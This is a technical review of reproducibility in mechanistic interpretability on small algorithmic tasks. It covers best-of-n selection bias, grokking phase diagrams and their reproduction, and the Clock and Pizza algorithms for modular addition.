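# Reproducibility of Interpretability Results on Small Algorithmic Tasks under Hyperparameter Variation

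## Small algorithmic tasks, training settings and what a sweep measures

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained neural network computes its answers, in enough detail that a person could write the procedure down. Much of their evidence comes from small networks trained on tasks with exact answers, such as sorting a list, reversing a string, counting how often each symbol occurs or adding two numbers. A typical paper reports a network's accuracy and describes the algorithm found inside it. Both results come from one or a few training runs, under settings the researchers chose. With different starting weights, number of layers or mix of training examples, the new network may score differently, or it may reach the same score using a different algorithm. Reproducibility under hyperparameter variation is the extent to which the original results hold after such changes.

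### Why the tasks are small

Researchers like to train neural networks to sort eight numbers because a few lines of ordinary code give the right answer for every input, so the labels are not in dispute. They can also look in the network for any of several known sorting algorithms as candidate mechanisms.

The inputs are also few enough to list. There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 sequences of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six, and *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tested counting networks on every one. English sentences are too numerous to test this way. Retraining also takes little compute. The paper's estimate for 2,160 training runs is 260 to 415 hours of GPU time, or roughly seven to twelve minutes a run.

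Knowing the right answers to a task is not enough to know which algorithm a network uses to compute them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) observed in *Tracr* that the programs inside trained transformers are usually unknown, so nobody can say for certain whether an interpretation succeeded. They built a compiler that turns a human-written program into network weights, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithm is known.

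Small models may also be harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of different sizes under randomly drawn settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss; at 134 million, 28.1% did. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not reliably see how loss falls with size. The pattern was clear but imprecise with 64 settings, and became accurate only with 256. These percentages for language models do not carry over to sorting, but the trend is a reason for caution because networks for algorithmic tasks are often even smaller and many papers try only a few settings.

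### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (letters, digits, words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. These vectors, as they pass from layer to layer, form the residual stream, which works as the network's memory. Two kinds of component read from it and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over the positions in the sequence and brings back a weighted average of what it finds there. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, write one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as

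xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + MLP(xᵢ₋₁ + MHA(xᵢ₋₁))

where xᵢ is the residual stream after layer i and MHA is the summed output of that layer's attention heads. The plus signs matter. Each component adds its result to the stream, so later layers can still use what earlier ones wrote there. The letters L, H and M stand for the number of layers, of attention heads per layer and of MLPs per layer.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned these parts into a small programming language, RASP. Its two main operations are *select* and *aggregate*. *Select* compares every position with every other by some rule and produces a table of true and false entries, which corresponds to an attention pattern. *Aggregate* takes that table and a sequence of values, and for each row averages the values in the selected columns. If a row selects a single position, it copies the value there. Operations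 that act on each position alone correspond to the MLPs.

String reversal needs only two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey" the indices are 0, 1, 2 and the length is 3, so length − index − 1 gives 2, 1, 0. The table is then

```
F F T
F T F
T F F
```

The first row selects position 2 and copies "y", the second copies "e", the third copies "h", and the output is "yeh". A transformer does not receive the sequence length as an input, so RASP computes it with another select and aggregate. Every position averages a sequence that has a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere, gets 1/3, and inverts it to get 3. Reversal therefore takes two layers, one to find the length and one to do the swap.

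That program proves that a transformer can reverse strings this way, but it is not evidence that training will find the same solution. Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs, which are transformers constrained so that a script can convert them into Python code. Their best network for reversal had three layers with eight heads each, while the hand-written solution uses two layers and one head. They concluded that the learned solutions might be quite different from human ones.

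### Settings, seeds and scores

Training adjusts a network's weights. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training starts, such as the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the number of passes through the data. A configuration is a complete set of hyperparameter values. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights. Running the same code with the same configuration and seed should in principle produce the same network, while changing the seed produces a different one.

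A sweep is the whole batch of training runs in a grid search or a random search. In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination. In a random search, the researcher draws configurations from chosen ranges. Lee and colleagues used a grid of one to four layers, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 MLPs per layer, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 configurations. They trained each configuration with five seeds, giving 240 networks for every task.

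Treating the seed as one more hyperparameter is convenient for some of the arithmetic below, but variation across seeds and variation across configurations can differ a lot in size. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, for networks that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data. In 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more across configurations than across seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. If small algorithmic tasks behave similarly, rerunning one good configuration with five new seeds tests only the smaller source of variation.

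Token accuracy is the share of scored output positions that are correct. Sequence accuracy is the share of inputs for which every scored position is correct. Outputs often contain padding, so researchers must decide whether to score those positions.

Suppose the input is 5 2 7 1 4 4 0 3 and the network returns 0 1 2 3 4 5 5 7. The correct answer is 0 1 2 3 4 4 5 7, so seven of the eight positions are right. Token accuracy on this input is 87.5%, but sequence accuracy is zero because one position is wrong. A network that makes one such error on every input has 87.5% token accuracy and 0% sequence accuracy. Another network that gets seven in eight inputs entirely right and every position of the eighth wrong would score 87.5% on both.

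So token accuracy alone doesn't determine sequence accuracy. If every output has eight scored positions and a share e of all positions is wrong, sequence accuracy is between max(0, 1 − 8e) and 1 − e. At 95% token accuracy, that range is 60% to 95%. If errors were independent across positions, sequence accuracy would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Real errors cluster, so the only way to find sequence accuracy is to count the correct sequences directly.

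### Four claims in one result

Imagine a paper which reports that a small transformer sorts with 99.8% accuracy, and that it does so by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. A reader could take any of these claims from it:

1. Some run reaches the reported score.
2. A typical run reaches the reported score.
3. This network uses the mechanism described.
4. Training generally produces that mechanism.

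Publishing one network's weights is enough to establish that some run reaches a given score, since anyone can load the network and test it again. Establishing that a typical run reaches it requires the distribution of scores across seeds, and also across configurations if the claim is about the architecture in general.

Retraining cannot test the claim that this particular network counts smaller numbers, because it produces a different network. Testing the claim requires analysing the original weights, for example by checking whether disabling the supposed counting heads breaks the sorting in the predicted way. The result can also depend on the settings of that analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that search a network for the sub-network responsible for a behaviour, and found that small changes in input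 data or hyperparameters gave "vastly different circuits". Researchers can therefore disagree about the mechanism even when they analyse the same weights.

To show that training generally produces a mechanism, researchers have to repeat that analysis over many independently trained networks. This claim therefore takes the most work to establish of the four, and a single worked example supports it very little. For example, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on double histogram, the task of counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. During training they rewarded the network both for correct outputs and for attention patterns that matched their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns suggested that it had learned to replicate the program. This is decent evidence about that network's mechanism, but it doesn't show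 what the network would have learned without the reward for matching attention patterns.

### Picking the best of many runs

Papers on small tasks often report the best network from a sweep. Friedman and colleagues, for instance, ran a grid search over layers, heads and MLPs and reported the best model's score for each task. This is acceptable if the claim is that some run succeeds, but it misleads readers who take the score as typical.

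If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate of a single run | Best of 5 | Best of 40 | Best of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99.99% | practically certain |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | practically certain |
| 2% | 10% | 55% | 99% |

With a grid of 48 configurations and five seeds, a training method that fails 98 times in 100 will almost certainly produce at least one successful network to report. If success rates vary across configurations but the average stays the same, the chance of at least one success is as high or higher.

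By the same arithmetic, a few failed runs are weak evidence against an original result. If one in five training runs succeeds, a replicator who trains five networks will see no successes about a third of the time. Five failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 45%. After forty failures in a row, the limit drops to about 7%.

Scores come in degrees, so it helps to have the average of the best score as well. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived it from a simple observation: the best of n runs is at most v exactly when all n runs are at most v, and for independent runs that has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of one run. Subtracting the probability that all runs fall strictly below v leaves the probability that the best equals v, and so

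E[best of n] = Σᵥ v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Say that one run in five scores 100% and the others 40%. The expected score of a single run is 52%, of the best of five 80.3%, and of the best of forty 99.99%. The training method is identical in all three cases.

In practice P is unknown, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the scores they observed. They used the formula to show that which model comes out ahead can depend on how many configurations are tried. On a sentence classification task, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten random configurations, but a convolutional neural network overtook it when more were tried.

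Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the plug-in estimate is biased and tends to be too low. If a sweep consists of five runs, one at 100% and four at 40%, the formula gives 80.3% for the best of five instead of 100%, because it treats the runs as if the same one could be drawn twice. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a study of program search with language models, avoids this repetition by averaging the best score over random subsets of forty recorded seeds.

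The second, more serious caution is sampling noise. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 search rounds from the same data and got contradictory answers on whether one text classifier ever beats another. They recommend confidence bands, and start from bounds on P itself. With the simplest bound they discuss, five runs estimate the proportion of runs below any given score to within 61 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, forty runs to within 21 points, and 240 runs to within about 9. Tighter bounds exist, but five seeds still provide weak evidence about a distribution.

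All of this assumes independent draws from one distribution, which holds for new seeds of a fixed configuration and for random search. A grid violates the assumption because a person chose its points, so a best-of-n curve computed from a grid describes only that grid.

### How the grid decides the answer

The choice of hyperparameter values in a sweep can matter more than the number of runs. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated an earlier image-classification comparison of optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights in training. The original grid varied the learning rate but left the other settings of Adam, a popular optimiser, at their default values, and Adam did worse than plain stochastic gradient descent. The difference disappeared when the new comparison also varied ε, a small constant in Adam's update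 rule.

Both experiments were careful, and confidence intervals did not reveal the problem because they measure only the noise within a grid. Cooper and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter deception. They model it with a demon that can run any number of searches, with any grids and seeds, and then show the researcher a selection of the logs without falsifying any of them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that every search can be reproducible and the conclusion still misleading. Rerunning the original code on the original grid therefore does not guard against the problem.

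When no configuration in a sweep learns a small algorithmic task, such as matching brackets, researchers are likely to blame the architecture by mistake. The sweep may have used only the default learning rate, so the result does not show that the architecture cannot learn the task.

A related problem arises when the best configuration sits at the edge of the grid. The standard advice, in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012), is to treat a best value near the border as a hint that better ones lie beyond it, and to search further. It is only a hint, because scores might keep rising, level off or fall past the border, where the grid has no results. The best configuration can also land on an edge by chance. In the grid of 48 configurations above, 30 have at least one of the three sizes at its largest value, so a configuration picked at random would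 be on an upper edge more than half the time.

Omi and colleagues use a better check. They compare the share of their top tenth of runs that have some hyperparameter within 5% of a border with the share among all runs. For one algorithm, 85.4% of the top runs were near a border, but so were 85.2% of all its runs. Sweeps on algorithmic tasks could include the same comparison without any extra training. It would show whether good runs are concentrated near the borders, though finding out how runs perform beyond them would still require a wider grid.

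### Kinds of replication

Dodge and colleagues prefer a broad notion of reproducibility, in which two groups with different implementations should reach the same conclusion about which method is better. Much of the work on small networks falls well short of this standard, and the word "replication" refers to several different exercises.

The narrowest sweep keeps every setting fixed except the seed. It measures how typical the reported score was for that configuration and, if somebody also analyses the new networks, how typical the mechanism was. It cannot show whether the result depends on one lucky learning rate.

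Repeating the whole grid also repeats the selection of the best run, so the best scores from two sweeps are comparable only if both sweeps have the same number of runs. A grid of 48 configurations gives 48 chances at a high score with one seed per configuration and 240 with five. We would expect the smaller sweep to have a lower maximum even if nothing else had changed.

A wider grid includes every setting in the old one, so its best score should be at least as high, apart from random variation between runs. A higher best score is therefore consistent with the originally reported score, but it can overturn a claim about limits, such as "this architecture fails at the task". It can also overturn a claim about mechanism if the larger networks compute the answer differently.

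The effect of changing the data is harder to interpret. New training examples may include longer inputs, rarer symbols or more ties, and the test set usually changes too. If the score drops, the old network may have relied on quirks of the old examples, or the new test may be harder. Scoring both networks on both test sets would help distinguish these explanations. If a paper reports only the new network's score on the new test set, readers can't tell which is right.

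Reproduction with independent code is the most demanding kind because it is the most likely to expose errors that everyone else has inherited. Before training on addition, Lee and colleagues found two faults in the example generator they had taken from earlier work. It treated a whole answer as a single token instead of separate digits, and it restricted the second number to one digit although the task allowed two. They corrected both faults and note that differences between their addition scores and earlier ones partly reflect the changed examples, so their scores are not a clean test of the earlier training results.

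## When small networks generalise: phase diagrams and their reproduction (2022–2023)

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 95 + 5 is 3. The addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Researchers train a network on some of them and test whether it can predict the rest, which form the validation set.

### Grokking

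In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. Their best-known run learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates, but validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. They called this delayed jump "grokking".

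They chose the settings of that run to make the delay stand out. It had a budget of one million updates, ten times their usual number, and did not use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. On another table, which combines permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. The learning rate had to fall within a range of about one order of magnitude.

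The amount of data mattered even more. When training used 25–30% of the permutation table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. If that rate holds, removing five points makes generalisation take five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

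### The toy model and the four regimes

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied delayed generalisation in a network simple enough to analyse. Each number i has a trainable vector Eᵢ, called its embedding. The network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a small MLP, the decoder, which produces the answer.

Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If training arranges the embeddings of these four numbers in a parallelogram, so that E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. If all the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, every such equality holds.

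Their "effective theory" leaves out the decoder and describes the embeddings as if they moved downhill on a simpler loss:

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σ |Eₖ|²

The first sum runs over the N pairs of training examples with the same total, so the loss falls as the required parallelograms form. Dividing by the overall size of the embeddings stops them from lowering the loss by shrinking to zero. In this theory the slowest part of the error decays like e^(−λt), so the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ. With too little data λ is usually zero, because some embeddings can leave the line without raising the loss. For the numbers 0 to 9 the theory predicts a critical point at about 40% of the 55 possible sums, or 22 examples. Trained networks showed a transition in the same place.

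To study the decoder's settings as well, Liu and colleagues ran grid searches and sorted the results into four regimes:

| Regime | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 updates | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 updates | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 updates |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 updates or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
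| Confusion | No | No | – |

A phase diagram colours each cell of the grid by its regime. For toy addition, the axes were the decoder's learning rate, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and its weight decay, from zero to 10 or 20. Decoders with a high learning rate memorised if weight decay was low and ended in confusion if it was high. Grokking lay between memorisation and comprehension, and Liu and colleagues took this to suggest that grokking is a symptom of badly tuned hyperparameters. They found the same four regimes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the starting weights.

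These labels depend heavily on the cut-offs. Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorisation in this table, since it had barely begun to generalise after 100,000 updates. The toy addition task had only ten validation sums, so a network had to get all ten right to score above 90%. For MNIST, Liu and colleagues lowered the validation threshold to 60%.

### The reproduction study

Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) repeated the work for the ML Reproducibility Challenge in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. They wrote that the original paper had no open-source code, and reimplemented all the experiments they describe. A version of the original paper links to ejmichaud's *grokking-squared* repository, but the link may have been added too late for them to use.

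The paper did not state the activation function of the toy model or the batch size for MNIST. The replicators wrote their own implementation but took such details from code that Liu and colleagues sent on request. They did not run that code.

The reproduction recovered the phase diagrams for the toy model. It found similar behaviour on MNIST, but its wider range of hyperparameters revealed an extra area of memorisation. It also argued that the region originally labelled memorisation was "even more delayed grokking", and called the original findings about MNIST incomplete.

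The original MNIST diagram makes this plausible. Liu and colleagues found memorisation there at low learning rates and low weight decay, whereas in the toy model it appeared at high decoder learning rates. Training is slowest at low learning rates, so those runs are the most likely to reach the limit before they generalise.

Shabalin and colleagues also investigated how consistent the regimes are when the data and starting weights change, and proposed smooth phase diagrams because they are easier to read. Repeating every cell with several seeds requires a lot of compute on MNIST, where a run takes about 100,000 updates, or half an hour on one GPU. The whole study used about 125 GPU hours, which would be enough for about 250 such runs. That would cover a 15 × 15 grid with one seed per cell or a 7 × 7 grid with five.

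### Sharp borders from single seeds

Gradual borders have a statistical advantage besides readability. Suppose a network generalises once weight decay exceeds 0.03 with one seed, 0.05 with another and 0.1 with a third. A diagram made with only the first seed has a sharp border at 0.03, and one made with only the third has a sharp border at 0.1. Readers can't tell from either diagram that two of the three seeds succeed at 0.07. Using a new seed for each cell would produce a speckled band, so readers could at least see that results vary there. Estimating the probability of generalisation, however, takes several seeds per cell.

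Liu and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used per cell. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) mapped addition modulo 23 with 1,890 transformers and used seed 0 for all of them.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead measured success rates for a transformer with 11,856 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. A run succeeded if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out sums, with or without a long delay. Over ten or more seeds per setting, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Someone who trained one network at each value, with independent seeds, would have about an even chance of seeing success only at 0.1 (0.8 × 0.73 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53), and could wrongly conclude that networks never succeed at the two lowest settings.

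All of Ootani's networks start from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed changes only the data split and the order of the examples. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one processor thread and again with four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome flipped for 49 seeds, but the totals were close, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. A replicator might therefore reproduce the success rate, but not necessarily the outcome of a given seed.

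Seeds seem to matter less far from a border. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean. The largest, 18%, came from a configuration near the border, where chance can determine whether a network groks within 150,000 updates. Random outcomes are also possible in theory, since Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) derived an exact grokking probability for two simplified models. So the broad regions of a phase diagram may well be reproducible even if a border drawn from one seed is not.

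The results would depend on training length even with more seeds. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* fits the border between memorisation and grokking with a curve on which the learning rate η is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ. With the optimiser used there, weight decay alone multiplies the weights by about e^(−ηλT) over T updates, so after a given number of updates the shrinkage is the same everywhere on the curve. If this shrinkage triggers generalisation, training for longer than the 60,000 updates used would turn some memorising cells into grokking ones. Shabalin and colleagues raised the same ambiguity for MNIST.

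### Settings missing from the axes

A phase diagram over learning rate and weight decay holds everything else fixed. Since 2025, several groups have moved networks between regimes by changing other factors.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. These networks compute a score z for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of all the e^z values. Once every training answer is right, the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all the scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the exponential for the correct answer is so large that rounding removes the others from the sum (in 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about one ten-millionth to 1 has no effect). The computed loss is then exactly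 zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning can stop before the network generalises. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

The researchers tested the explanation on addition modulo 113, with 40% of the table for training and no weight decay. Ordinary networks memorised the training data, but networks grokked when the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. When they instead removed the part of each gradient that only scales up the scores, the networks generalised quickly without first overfitting. The outcome can therefore be memorisation, grokking or something close to comprehension without any change in weight decay.

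Rounding errors may explain some conflicting reports about weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found no grokking without weight decay, slow grokking at 0.1 and faster grokking at 0.2 to 0.3, but Power and colleagues' division run grokked without any. Prieto and colleagues point out that networks can grok without regularisation if the training set is large enough, because rounding errors then set in later.

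Their results also count against the idea that generalisation requires small weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss when weights are large, but the networks with the modified softmax grokked while their weights grew. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, built an optimiser that removes the delay before generalisation and also finds solutions with large weights.

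Reports also differ on the effect of the learning rate. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) used three seeds per cell and plotted the fraction of runs that grokked. Varying the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² changed how fast networks grokked but not which operations they could learn. That range is far wider than the window Power and colleagues reported, although the tasks and training budgets differed.

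Changing only the data split can remove grokking altogether. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) first reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97, training on a random half of the table. They then used a split of the same size that always kept a + b and b + a on the same side. Validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. Under a random split, about half the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training data, and the network apparently needs many of these mirror images to generalise. Grokking gradually returned as the share of mirror pairs kept together fell from 100% towards 70%. The problem doesn't arise in Liu and colleagues' toy model, which treats i + j and j + i as one example.

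Tian and colleagues also argue that as the training set carries more information, grokking eventually disappears under any hyperparameters, and networks either learn the task or fail. However, plentiful data may not always prevent grokking, since Carvalho and colleagues (2025) produced it with dense data and minimal tuning.

Most of these results move the borders between the four regimes but leave the categories usable. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* is an exception. Prakash and Martin trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images for much longer and saw test accuracy collapse while training accuracy stayed perfect. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar late collapse. Liu and colleagues' criteria use only the first time that accuracy passes a threshold, so a network that generalised and later collapsed would still count as comprehension or grokking.

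### Timing and mechanism

A phase diagram classifies networks by their accuracy during training, so networks that learn different algorithms can fall in the same phase. Liu and colleagues also examined the embeddings of one transformer trained on addition modulo 53, and saw them form a circle as the network generalised. This would fit the trigonometric algorithm that other researchers have found in such networks.

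Ootani found no clean circle in the embeddings of the smaller networks, even though some of them generalised. Tian and colleagues looked for the frequencies associated with the trigonometric algorithm in the networks that failed on the mirrored split. Some frequencies still stood out, though much less than in the network that grokked, so a partial trace of the algorithm was not enough to predict generalisation.

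## Modular addition: two algorithms or one (2023–2025)

In 2023 a research group worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, in enough detail to check each step against the weights. Later that year a second group changed how the network combines its two inputs and reported a different algorithm with the same perfect accuracy. In 2025 a third group argued that the two algorithms are the same. Nearly all the networks answer every sum correctly, so accuracy can't show whether they use one algorithm or two.

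### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and outputs the c with the highest one. With these settings, it groks after about 10,000 passes through the data.

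The algorithm they found treats numbers as angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. A full turn doesn't change the position on the clock, so the sum lands at 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and set w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. The embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle and b at (cos wb, sin wb). The attention and MLP layers then multiply these coordinates and combine the products:

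cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This gives the point on the circle at the sum of the two angles. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c, and the network uses them to compute

cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. When p is prime, no other c gives exactly 1.

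A single frequency is enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Modulo 113 with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the right one. The logits are therefore a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock.

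### How widely the Clock was checked

Nanda and colleagues analysed one network closely. Its later layers use five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) at those frequencies explain 95% of the variance in its logits. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines at a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. These polynomials contain products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), which the algorithm needs.

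A good fit could reflect a pattern that the network does not use, so the group tested this by deleting frequencies from the logits. Without the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance. Deleting everything else instead reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components were only adding noise.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main checks on four more seeds. These networks used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, but the same formulas fitted them. They also trained 27 more networks, varying the share of training data, the modulus (53 or 109), the number of layers and the regularisation. They concluded that all 21 of these networks that used weight decay implement some variation of the algorithm.

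The waves explain between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits in 20 of the 21 networks, but only 64% in the other, which was trained on 80% of the table. Each data fraction had only one seed, so the 64% could come from the setting or from chance. Three other networks, trained with light dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had eight or nine key frequencies and fits of 71–74%.

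The general form of the solution reproduced well, but the particular frequencies did not. These checks provide less evidence about how the MLP computes the products, which became the point of dispute.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they replaced the learned attention weights with constants, so that attention always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions. Constant attention can add the two numbers' embeddings but cannot multiply them. These networks still reached 100% accuracy.

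Their embeddings formed circles as before, but the next step was to average the two points:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The average lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b.

With modulus 12 and frequency 1 again, the points for 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, so their average is at 210°. Both 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 equal 2 modulo 12, but the average for 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices. Doubling the angle gives the same direction for both sides, because 2 × 210° = 420° is the same angle as 2 × 30° = 60°.

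The network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The left side is never off by more than about 0.17. The networks can build absolute values from ReLU, the function in their MLP neurons that keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Setting t = w(a+b)/2, and treating the sine in the same way, gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

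This is the Clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor. For 8 and 6 the factor is |cos 30°| = 0.87, so the correct answer's logit is still clearly the highest. For 9 and 3 it is |cos 90°| = 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle and their average is at the centre. Every candidate answer then gets a logit of zero, so the network has to get the answer from other frequencies.

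With modulus 12, more frequencies of the same kind would not be enough, because every odd frequency also gives zero for 9 and 3, and even frequencies give the same result for the answers 0 and 6. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor never falls below 0.027, and one circle can compensate where another's factor is small. In the network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, a single circle was enough for only 32.8% of sums, while the three main circles together reached 99.7%.

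That network also contained a companion for each main circle, with numbers embedded at twice the frequency. The companion adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the modulus-12 example, the first factor for 9 and 3 is −cos 180° = 1, so the companion gives a clear answer for this pair even though the main circle gives none. Zhong and colleagues suggested that companions form early to make up for this weakness and that weight decay later prunes them. Removing all of them from the finished network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

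"The Clock and the Pizza" tests the Pizza formula by keeping one main circle at a time and comparing the resulting logits with each algorithm's formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%, which is good evidence that this network's main circles work as the Pizza algorithm describes.

### The sweep over width and attention

Zhong and colleagues next asked which settings lead to which algorithm. They introduced an attention rate α, which mixes the learned attention matrix M with a matrix J consisting entirely of ones:

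M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The network has ordinary attention at α = 1 and constant attention at α = 0. Networks were classified automatically using two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to each embedding, taken over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The two gradients are identical if the output depends on the embeddings only through their sum. In the Clock, they usually point in different directions because the effect of changing each input depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for the example with constant attention and 33.4% for the one with learned attention.

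Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza network the difference largely determines the logit, so the ratio is low. The two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

At α = 0, gradient symmetricity partly measures the architecture. Constant attention gives the MLP the sum of the two embeddings, plus a copy of the second that bypasses attention. Unless that copy strongly affects the output, the gradients for the two embeddings must be similar whatever the MLP does with its input. Distance irrelevance does not have this problem, and Zhong and colleagues treated it as the decisive measure for identifying the Pizza algorithm.

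The paper describes three groups of networks, all trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. The first group consisted of one-layer transformers of width 128, with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the second group, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. Networks in the third group had two to four layers. The paper reports 226 GPU-days for the whole project but not the number of training runs.

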